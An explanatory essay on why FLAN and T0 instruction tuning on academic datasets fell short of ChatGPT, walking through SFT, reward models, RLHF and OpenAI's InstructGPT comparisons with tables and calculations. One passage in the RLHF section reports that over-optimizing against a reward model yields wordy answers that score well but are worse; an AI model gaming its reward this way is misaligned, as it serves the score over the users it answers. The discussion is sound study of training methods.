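# Why instruction tuning on academic tasks (FLAN, T0) did not produce an assistant like ChatGPT

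## What are instruction tuning, human demonstrations and RLHF?

A language model is first trained to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it further on instructions paired with answers, so that it learns to carry out requests. Two models, FLAN from Google and T0 from the open research collaboration BigScience, made the method well known in the autumn of 2021. Both groups took existing research datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and rewrote the entries as instructions. The resulting models could follow instructions for research tasks outside their training data, but neither became popular with the public.

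A year later the public did take to ChatGPT. Its developer, OpenAI, had instead trained it on answers that people wrote to open-ended requests and on people's judgments about which of several answers was best. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments, and many people credit it with the difference in reception. But ChatGPT also differed from FLAN and T0 in several other ways, any of which could have mattered more.

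### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text. Its developers split a huge body of writing, most of it from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. To generate text, the model takes a prompt (the text it is given), adds a likely next token, then repeats the process with the longer text.

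Such a model treats a request as the start of a document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, gives the example of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," followed by similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. The guess is reasonable, because a line like that on the web may well belong to a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

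*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives another example, in which the prompt asks for a French translation of "The small dog" and the output is "The small dog crossed the road." Much stronger base models behave the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, produced when given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar year 2009. The output contains the right answer, but the user has to find it. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from a Llama base model, answered in two sentences.

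A skilled user can get better answers from a base model by writing the prompt so that the most likely continuation is the answer, for instance by putting a few questions with good answers before the real question. This is called prompt engineering, and it takes more work than most people will do just to ask a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, describes a competition in which two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best made GPT-3 follow instructions. The winning text helped a good deal, but human judges still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

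### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, and used their work to build a training set of about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. For the moon prompt, a labeler might write, "Some astronauts rode a big rocket to the moon. They walked around, picked up rocks and flew home." This is an open-ended demonstration, a full answer written by a person to a request that has many good answers.

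Training then makes the demonstration more probable, one token at a time. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single prompt $x$ and answer $y$ it comes to

$$L = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, $y_{<j}$ are the answer tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. The loss sums over only the answer tokens, with the prompt as context, so the model is not trained to write requests.

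Suppose the base model gives "Some" a probability of 0.01 as the first token after the moon prompt, because another exercise is far likelier. That token adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. Each later token adds to the loss in the same way, with the labeler's own earlier words as context, up to and including a special marker that ends the answer. Training on that marker teaches the model to stop, where a base model would run on to the calendar year 2009.

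The formula is the same wherever the answers come from. Jurafsky and Martin point out that SFT keeps the next-token objective of the original training and changes the data. Google's FLAN paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), introduced its method under the name "instruction tuning". Wei and colleagues wrote templates, which are fixed sentence patterns that turn a dataset entry into an instruction and a target answer. One example instruction is "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", where the target can be a single word. Writers have since used "instruction tuning" for nearly any SFT on requests and answers, including human demonstrations, which makes the older literature confusing to read. A less ambiguous name for what FLAN and T0 did is "academic instruction tuning", meaning SFT on existing research datasets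 that have been rewritten as instructions with templates.

So FLAN's training did not differ in principle from the first stage of InstructGPT's. If one worked better than the other, the cause must be the data, the base model or the details of the training run.

SFT is inherently limited on requests like the one about the moon, because thousands of explanations would please a six-year-old but the loss rewards only the one the labeler wrote. The training data also contains no bad answers marked as bad.

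### Comparison data, the reward model and RLHF

Comparison data addresses both problems. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the moon prompt, and a labeler ranks them. One answer might be simple and correct, another correct but full of words like "trajectory", and a third might discuss Mars instead. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each recording which answer is better, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The set covered about 33,000 prompts. As Jurafsky and Martin observe, a person can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, so preferences can be collected where demonstrations would be hard to write. But preferences are noisy; OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

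People cannot rank every answer that a model produces during training, so the next step is to train a reward model to predict their preferences. A reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it gives a prompt and answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers' scores matches how likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. For the moon prompt, the simple correct answer should end up with a higher score than the one about trajectories.

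The next step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody writes or ranks answers during this loop, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted far from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and too much optimization against it produces bad answers that score well. The penalty doesn't fully prevent this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said the model was often too wordy, and attributed this to trainers' preference for long answers that look thorough and to this kind of over-optimization.

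According to Lambert, SFT pushes the model toward a specific next token, while RLHF works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better and which to avoid. Later methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. The term "preference training" covers both RLHF and these later methods.

After SFT and RLHF, InstructGPT answered the moon prompt with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", plus a clause about sending the pictures back to earth. It's a decent answer for a six-year-old. Because the model had been through both stages, the before-and-after example can't show which one produced the improvement.

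### From FLAN to ChatGPT

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, give release dates for the academic models. Set beside OpenAI's releases, the order is:

- September 2021: Google presents FLAN, with 137 billion parameters. It does not release the model.
- October 2021: BigScience releases T0, with up to 11 billion parameters, for anyone to download.
- 27 January 2022: OpenAI announces InstructGPT, with up to 175 billion parameters, and makes it the default model for its paying developers.
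- October 2022: Google presents Flan-PaLM, which applies academic instruction tuning on a far larger scale (1,836 tasks and up to 540 billion parameters).
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Academic instruction tuning and training on human demonstrations developed in parallel. OpenAI made an early version of InstructGPT, trained on demonstrations alone, available to customers in January 2021, eight months before FLAN, and Google was still enlarging its collection of academic tasks a month before ChatGPT came out.

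Here a "ChatGPT-like assistant" means a model that gives a useful, full answer to most requests that ordinary people type, keeps doing so over several turns, and needs no prompt engineering. One of the samples in the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022), shows an exchange over several turns. A user pastes in some code that doesn't work, ChatGPT asks whether that is all of it, and the user replies that it is only part of the code and that the error never surfaces. The reply makes sense only in light of ChatGPT's question, and ChatGPT responds to it with a possible cause and a fix. OpenAI picked the sample, so it illustrates the definition but is weak evidence of how often the model managed this.

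The definition deliberately excludes access. ChatGPT was free to use in a browser and FLAN was not available at all, which must account for some of the gap in popularity. But T0 had been available to download for more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and access can't explain why two models answer the same question differently.

### Five rival explanations

In a Twitter thread on 27 February 2023, Shayne Longpre, lead author of *The Flan Collection*, divided OpenAI's method into instruction tuning, open-ended and creative prompts, and human feedback (Longpre, 2023). The public collections had only the instruction tuning. Longpre estimated that more than 95% of their content was academic, short-answer, traditional language-processing tasks, which researchers favor because a program can grade them. The thread gives no count to support this figure, though few people knew those collections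 better. Longpre also questioned the habit of giving RLHF most of the credit, and asked whether anyone would need human feedback at all if the public had enough varied, open-ended requests with good answers.

Longpre's "open-ended prompts" bundle together two things that an experiment can pull apart, the requests and the way people answer them. The thread adds a guess that ChatGPT also gained from training on dialogue, and it leaves out the base model. That makes five candidates:

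1. The requests. Research datasets contain few of the things people ask an assistant for, such as a story, a plan or an explanation for a child.
2. The answers. Academic targets are often a word or a phrase, and a model that trains on them will learn to answer in a word or a phrase, perhaps even when the request calls for more.
3. The chat format. ChatGPT's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI converted the older InstructGPT data into dialogue as well.
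4. The base model. OpenAI described its fine-tuning as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the process used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. If so, a weaker base model has less to unlock. ChatGPT started from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series.
5. RLHF. On this view SFT of any kind gets a model only part of the way, and the training on human preferences makes the assistant.

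People who build these models have disagreed most about RLHF. Lambert, who has built such models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Lambert thinks the evidence clearly contradicted this view and that the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead. Their success is weak evidence on its own, because they also had better base models and more money for data.

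Comparing ChatGPT with T0 doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference either, because the two differ in all five ways and OpenAI's announcement reports no experiment that removes one of them. The evidence that can separate their effects comes from InstructGPT, whose paper includes versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data, and from the open models that other groups trained later.

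## How were FLAN and T0 built, and what were they good at?

Wei and colleagues built FLAN from 62 existing public datasets, because writing thousands of instructions and answers from scratch would have taken a lot of work. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, including translation, summarization, sentiment (is this review positive or negative?), paraphrase (do two sentences mean the same thing?) and closed-book question answering, where the model answers trivia or science questions without a reference text.

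Another cluster covers natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. An item from the CommitmentBank dataset shows how an entry becomes an instruction:

1. The entry contains a passage, a statement and a label. In the passage, a speaker talks about riding an exercise bike in front of the television and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The statement is "she really enjoys it", and the label marks a contradiction.
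2. A template puts the passage first and then adds a question: Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"?
3. A suffix headed OPTIONS lists the permitted answers, here "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say".
4. The label becomes the target, "No".

SFT then raises the probability of that one word. Translations and summaries have longer targets, capped at 256 tokens (roughly 190 words).

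The FLAN team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, so that the model would see the same task in different words. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

The OPTIONS suffix lists the possible answers in the prompt, so the model has the exact wording to use. This helps with scoring. A common way to grade a yes/no task is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" and take the more probable word as its answer. Without the list, a model can spread its probability over many ways of agreeing, which leaves less for the exact word "yes".

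The datasets differ greatly in size, so Google capped each at 30,000 examples and sampled a dataset with 30,000 examples no more often than one with 3,000. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, was pretrained on about ten thousand times as many.

### How FLAN did on unseen tasks

A model trained on one natural language inference dataset will probably do well on another, so testing it on the second shows little about whether it can follow a new instruction. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole clusters of similar datasets. To test inference, they trained a model without the inference or paraphrase clusters, since the two are so similar. They repeated this for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" is a family of models, each trained with different clusters left out. The main tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt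 contained an instruction and the item to solve, but no solved examples.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 is the larger model. On 10 datasets, it also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. For both counts, FLAN used the template that did best on a separate set of development examples. The scores below are averages over templates, which better indicate how FLAN would do with a typical wording.

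| Dataset and task | LaMDA-PT (FLAN's base) | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA: science questions with four options | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| StoryCloze: choose the ending of a short story | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| RTE: natural language inference | 73.3 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| ANLI, round 3: harder natural language inference | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| Winogrande: work out whom a sentence refers to | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

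*Zero-shot accuracy in percent, from Wei and colleagues.*

FLAN was made by tuning LaMDA-PT, so comparing it with GPT-3 mixes the effect of tuning with the differences between the two base models. On RTE, LaMDA-PT was already ten points ahead of GPT-3, and tuning added another five. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a large margin, but its average of 80.2 was slightly below LaMDA-PT's 81.0. OpenBookQA is much better evidence that the method works, because tuning raised the score from 41.8 to 77.4.

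Even the comparison with LaMDA-PT is slightly uneven, because the two models were given different prompts. LaMDA-PT, like other base models, tended to continue FLAN's instructions instead of following them, so the team gave it OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts. They did not adapt those prompts for LaMDA-PT, so it could perhaps have scored higher.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already look like text prediction. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks in commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out whom or what a word refers to), which the team had framed as sentences or paragraphs to complete. The team suggests that instructions are largely redundant when the task matches what the base model was originally trained to do.

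### What FLAN's gains depended on

Wei and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered. In one experiment they held out inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning, and added the other training clusters one at a time, up to seven. Average performance on the held-out clusters kept rising without levelling off, though the sentiment cluster added almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised performance by almost 10% on average. Extra templates made very little difference, which surprised the team because they had written ten per dataset to stop the model from overfitting to one wording.

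Another experiment removed the instructions from training. In the barest version, each training example had only an input and a target, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." This model averaged 37.3 on four held-out task clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. A model trained with the task and dataset name before each input averaged 46.6. The averages combine accuracy with a translation score on a different scale, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order supports the idea that FLAN had learned something about reading instructions and that practice on many tasks would not have been enough by itself.

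Model size mattered most. Tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made it worse at 8 billion and below, possibly because a small model uses all its capacity on the 40 or so training tasks and has none left for learning to follow instructions in general. T0 soon gave reason to doubt this, at least as a general rule.

### T0 and the Public Pool of Prompts

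*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) suggests that GPT-3 can do tasks it was never explicitly trained on partly because the web already contains examples of them. Many websites, for example, are just lists of trivia questions with answers. The BigScience team wanted to know whether deliberately training on tasks could produce the same ability in a much smaller model, and whether training on many phrasings of each task would make the model less sensitive to how a user words a request.

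The second aim required many phrasings, so BigScience put out an open call for them. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets. The collection is called the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. Here a "prompt" is what the FLAN team called a template. It has an input, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and a target that turns the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Software fills in the braces from each entry in the dataset.

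The contributors had more freedom than FLAN's template writers. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora, explains, "I can merge questions if they are asking the same thing", and asks whether to merge two posts. Other prompts reverse the task, for instance by supplying a summary and asking for the document.

Prompt writers had freedom mostly over the input. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the software and guidelines behind P3, including a rule that the target should contain only the answer. A writer who wanted the words "The answer is" had to put them in the input, because varied target formats made it unclear what the model should produce. As a result, even when the question was chatty, T0 learned from a reply as bare as the dataset's own answer.

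T0's base model was a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters. T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the input and another part writes the output. It first trained to fill gaps in text, and the version that BigScience used had then trained on 100 billion more tokens to continue text in the ordinary way. BigScience released three main variants:

- T0 trained on 39 datasets.
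- T0+ added datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, for a total of 49.
- T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, for a total of 55.

Each addition made the model stronger but left fewer unseen tasks to test it on, so the main results come from plain T0.

T0's test resembled FLAN's, except that a single model was tested on all the held-out tasks, none of which it had been trained on. These were natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T0 improved on its base model on all 11 datasets, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of them with about a sixteenth of the parameters. On RTE, its median accuracy across prompts was 81%, compared with 52% for the base model (about chance) and 63.5% for GPT-3.

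The exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, where the task is to complete a sentence or passage. Removing the instructions raised T0's accuracy on HellaSwag from 34% to 58%. That agrees with FLAN's negative result and suggests that instructions can lower accuracy when the task is to continue a text. But removing them made little difference on Winogrande, so this explains only part of the problem.

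Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection designed to be difficult and unusual for language models. On 13 of them, at least one T0 variant beat every baseline model that Google had supplied. Some gains over T0's own base model were large, such as from 38% to 65% on VitaminC, while others were tiny, such as from 50.0% to 51.8% on syllogisms.

T0's results differ from FLAN's on two points. More prompts per dataset did help T0. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across wordings on 7. Training also improved T0 at 3 billion parameters, whereas it had harmed FLAN at 8 billion. The BigScience team suggests that either T5's different pretraining or the greater variety of T0's prompts could explain this. No experiment separates the two explanations, so the harm to FLAN may be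 specific to its base model or its templates.

GPT-3 did prove sensitive to prompt wording. The team tested it on RTE with ten differently worded prompts. It scored 58.8% with the one OpenAI had published, but its median on the other nine was 53%, close to guessing. T0's median across the same ten prompts was 81%. This is an improvement for anyone who doesn't want to do prompt engineering, and it came from academic data alone.

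### Super-NaturalInstructions

If more tasks help, an obvious next step is to collect far more of them. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with 88 contributors. Its instructions are also much fuller than FLAN's. They define each task in about 57 words, compared with FLAN's average of 8, and add examples of right and wrong outputs.

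The team trained Tk-Instruct, another 11-billion-parameter model based on T5, on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 unseen English ones. They were unhappy that FLAN and T0 had handled classification by ranking a fixed set of permitted answers. A model can do well at that without writing anything. Tk-Instruct had to generate its answer, and software scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The prompts for every model included the task definition and two solved examples.

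| Model or method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copy the output of one of the solved examples | 28.5 |
| T5 (T0's base model) | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

So a model that had trained only on academic tasks beat InstructGPT, which had 16 times as many parameters and had been through RLHF. One reason for caution is the scoring. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If $P$ is that sequence's share of the answer and $R$ its share of the reference, the usual score is

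$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer for the exercise bike item is "No". The answer "No" then has an $F$ of 1. The answer "No, she says she does not enjoy it" has one matching word out of eight, so $P = 1/8$, $R = 1$ and $F$ is about 0.22, even though a person might well prefer it.

The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the two solved examples showed InstructGPT what sort of output to give. Wang and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the models' outputs with the reference answers, and their ranking closely matched the ROUGE-L scores. The crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's output at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. It matters more that Tk-Instruct had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this format, and the other models had not.

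T0 scored only two points higher than its base model, and the team suspects this is because their instructions look so different from those in P3. T0 could handle new tasks in the style of prompt it had trained on, but apparently much of that ability didn't carry over to longer definitions with examples. People who use an assistant write in far more styles than these.

Training on more tasks also did not guarantee a better score. In their study of the larger Flan 2022 collection, Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each of the earlier collections and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 35.6% when trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4% on the original FLAN data and 46.1% on P3, although Super-NaturalInstructions has many times more tasks than either of the others.

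### What the projects were for

Longpre and colleagues write that FLAN, P3 and the predecessor of Super-NaturalInstructions were meant to train models to generalize to unseen instructions. FLAN and T0 did this on the tests their makers chose, which used a strict definition of unseen. But those tests all came from research datasets. Software graded the answers by accuracy or by similarity to a reference text, and neither group asked people whether they liked them.

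Wei and colleagues hoped that instruction tuning would make large models more accessible to non-technical users, which is part of what an assistant does. Their plans for future work covered more task clusters, other languages, training data for classifiers and reducing bias, but not conversation. Google had a separate dialogue model, LaMDA, fine-tuned from the same base model as FLAN.

The FLAN paper also includes some of the model's responses to requests outside the benchmarks. FLAN could make recommendations and change a sentence from present to past tense, but it failed to return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. It could also write a story, though the team selected the published one from sixteen outputs, each forced to a minimum length of 150, by keeping the one the model rated most probable.

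Sanh and colleagues give a few examples of bias and misinformation from T0++. The model answered "yes" when asked "Is the earth flat?" and when asked whether vaccines cause autism. The team picked these examples because the answers were bad, so they don't show how often T0++ was wrong, but they do show that it answered an ordinary user's yes/no question with a single word, just as it answered one from a dataset.

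## What happened when OpenAI trained its own model on FLAN and T0 data?

OpenAI ran the human comparison that the FLAN and T0 teams had left out. Besides InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on T0's. Labelers then compared the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers.

Every model in this comparison started from GPT-3, so the base model can't explain why one did worse than another. The chat format can't explain it either, because OpenAI converted its data into dialogue only later, for ChatGPT. The remaining possible causes are the requests and answers in the training data, and RLHF.

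### Where OpenAI's requests came from

GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions, so OpenAI first asked labelers to write some. The labelers made up some tasks and based other prompts on the uses people had described when applying for access. They also wrote instructions with several solved examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI used these prompts to train an early version of InstructGPT from demonstrations alone. It then collected the prompts that customers typed into this model in the Playground, its web page for experimenting with models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on their prompts.

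The resulting training sets mix the two sources very differently:

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

*Number of training prompts, from Ouyang and colleagues.*

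Customers wrote 80% of the prompts in the ranking set but only 11% of those in the demonstration set. The demonstration set was also less varied than its size suggests, because when a labeler wrote an instruction with several solved examples, OpenAI turned it into several training items, each with a different example as the one to answer. Many of the demonstrations were short, with a median answer of 18 tokens (about one sentence) for labelers' prompts and 39 tokens for customers'. So OpenAI's data overlapped with FLAN's more than readers might expect from the phrase "human demonstrations", and some of it was sentiment classification.

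The customers' prompts look much less like FLAN. Labelers sorted those in the ranking set into ten use cases:

| Use case | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
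| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10, and explain |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
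| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

*Shares from Ouyang and colleagues. The examples paraphrase prompts that OpenAI's researchers wrote in imitation of real ones.*

Nearly half of the prompts ask for a new piece of writing. Even the classification example asks for a label and an explanation, and an academic dataset would rarely include the explanation in its target.

### How OpenAI trained the academic copies

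FLAN's data came to about 1.2 million examples. For the T0 copy, Ouyang and colleagues sampled one million of the 96 million examples in the larger T0++ collection to keep the amounts similar. They trained on each example at most once, tried two learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters), and saved versions of the model during training.

OpenAI chose among the saved versions of each copy by using the reward model to score their answers to a separate set of customer-style prompts. The FLAN copy's score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that more of the same data would not have helped. The best-scoring version of each copy had trained on 896,000 examples.

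That is about 70 times as many examples as OpenAI's SFT model had. The SFT model trained on its 12,725 demonstrations 16 times, but even counting repeats it saw only about 204,000 examples. If the models trained on FLAN and T0 did worse, a lack of training data was not the reason.

### What the labelers preferred

The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. For each prompt, labelers graded every answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. OpenAI told them to favor helpful, truthful and harmless answers and warned them against long, rambling ones. In borderline cases, labelers were to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

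On the average grades, both academic copies beat plain GPT-3, roughly matched GPT-3 with the carefully written opening text, and fell below the SFT model. InstructGPT came out on top. Its win rates against each of the others were:

| InstructGPT's opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the carefully written opening text | 71% ± 4 |
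| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations (the SFT model) | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN data | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 79% ± 4 |

*From Ouyang and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals.*

Training on academic data helped, but not by much. GPT-3 with the opening text did at least as well against InstructGPT as the copies trained on academic data. Nearly 900,000 academic examples therefore improved results for OpenAI's customers about as much as two team members had with an hour each of prompt engineering. An advantage of the academic copies is that nobody needs to add the text to every request.

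InstructGPT's training, by contrast, more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the opening text. The large copies of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data were about as good as GPT-3 with that text, so the small InstructGPT may well have beaten them too. Ouyang and colleagues don't report that comparison, and inferring it from each model's results against GPT-3 is risky, as the next calculation shows.

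### How much of the gap came from the data?

The SFT model is the useful comparison here. Like the academic copies, it was trained without reinforcement learning, but on different data. InstructGPT differs from it mainly in having been through RLHF. When Ouyang and colleagues also compared the academic copies with the SFT model, the FLAN copy won 29.8% of the time and the T0 copy 26.8%, each give or take two percentage points.

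Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT model. This is strange, because the SFT model beat the FLAN copy about 70% of the time and InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time, yet they present only the second result as a large improvement. A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much, so a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin, but InstructGPT's wins could also have been narrow. The NeurIPS version of the paper keeps the phrase "slightly worse" and leaves the FLAN and T0 win rates out of the main text, which makes the effect of the data easy to miss.

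It is tempting to go further and work out what share of the total improvement came from the data. Win rates themselves can't be added, since two steps of 70% would make 140%. The usual approach is to convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even match has log-odds of 0, and a win rate of 73% has log-odds of about 1. The reward model's scores use the same scale. If each model's quality were a single number on this scale, the gap between the FLAN copy and the SFT model and the gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT would add up to the gap between the FLAN copy and InstructGPT.

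| | FLAN copy | T0 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the SFT model over the copy | 70.2% | 73.2% |
| Data step: the same result in log-odds | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| RLHF step: InstructGPT over the SFT model, in log-odds | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Predicted win rate of InstructGPT over the copy | 87% | 88% |
| Observed win rate of InstructGPT over the copy | 78% | 79% |

*Calculated from the win rates in Ouyang and colleagues, counting any ties as half a win for each side.*

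The steps are similar in size, but adding them gives predictions that are about nine points too high. Sampling error is unlikely to be the reason. The lowest prediction that the confidence intervals for the FLAN copy and InstructGPT allow is 84%, and the top of the observed interval is 82%.

A more likely reason is that the gaps between the models vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on 40% of prompts the FLAN copy, the SFT model and InstructGPT are equally good, so each wins half of its comparisons there. To produce the observed averages, the FLAN copy would have to beat the SFT model on 16% of the remaining prompts, and InstructGPT would have to beat the SFT model on 89%. On those prompts the log-odds add up to about 3.7, so InstructGPT would beat the FLAN copy 98% of the time. Its win rate over all the prompts would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 98%, or 79%, almost exactly what the labelers'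 choices gave. The 40% is made up, but the example shows that the log-odds could add on each prompt and still not add when calculated from average win rates.

Or perhaps no single number captures how good a model is. Different judges may care about different things, and the same judge may weigh them differently depending on which two answers are being compared. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), pairwise comparisons of language models are often not transitive, meaning that people can prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. OpenAI's models stay in a consistent order, and only the sizes of the gaps between them are inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports inconsistencies in both order and gap size when language models do the judging, and finds that rankings can change with the choice of baseline. OpenAI's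 judges were people, but its win rates also depend on a baseline, the SFT model.

So the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gap between the FLAN copy and InstructGPT came from the data and how much from RLHF. The observed gap is 1.27 in log-odds. If the data accounts for its full 0.86, about a third of the gap is left for RLHF, but if RLHF accounts for its full 1.02, only a fifth is left for the data. Either way, both made a difference, and the comparison with the SFT model shows that better data could beat academic instruction tuning without any reinforcement learning.

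Each step also changes more than one thing. The data step changes the requests and the answers together. The RLHF step adds many real customer requests, which were scarce in the demonstrations, so some of its benefit could come from training on those requests. It also took about twelve times as much computing power as training the SFT model. InstructGPT started from a model similar to the SFT model in the comparison, but one trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

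Ouyang and colleagues did not apply RLHF to a model trained on FLAN data. If such a model had matched InstructGPT, the choice of SFT data would hardly matter once RLHF followed. Later experiments measured the effect of RLHF on other models, but they can't fill this gap in OpenAI's comparison.

### OpenAI's explanation

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the academic copies' losses to a mismatch between the training tasks and customers' requests. Research datasets favor tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also argue that it is hard to get enough variety from research datasets, at least of the kind that real users care about. OpenAI made the same point more cautiously in its announcement, writing that the FLAN and T0 data was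 "not fully representative" of how people use deployed models.

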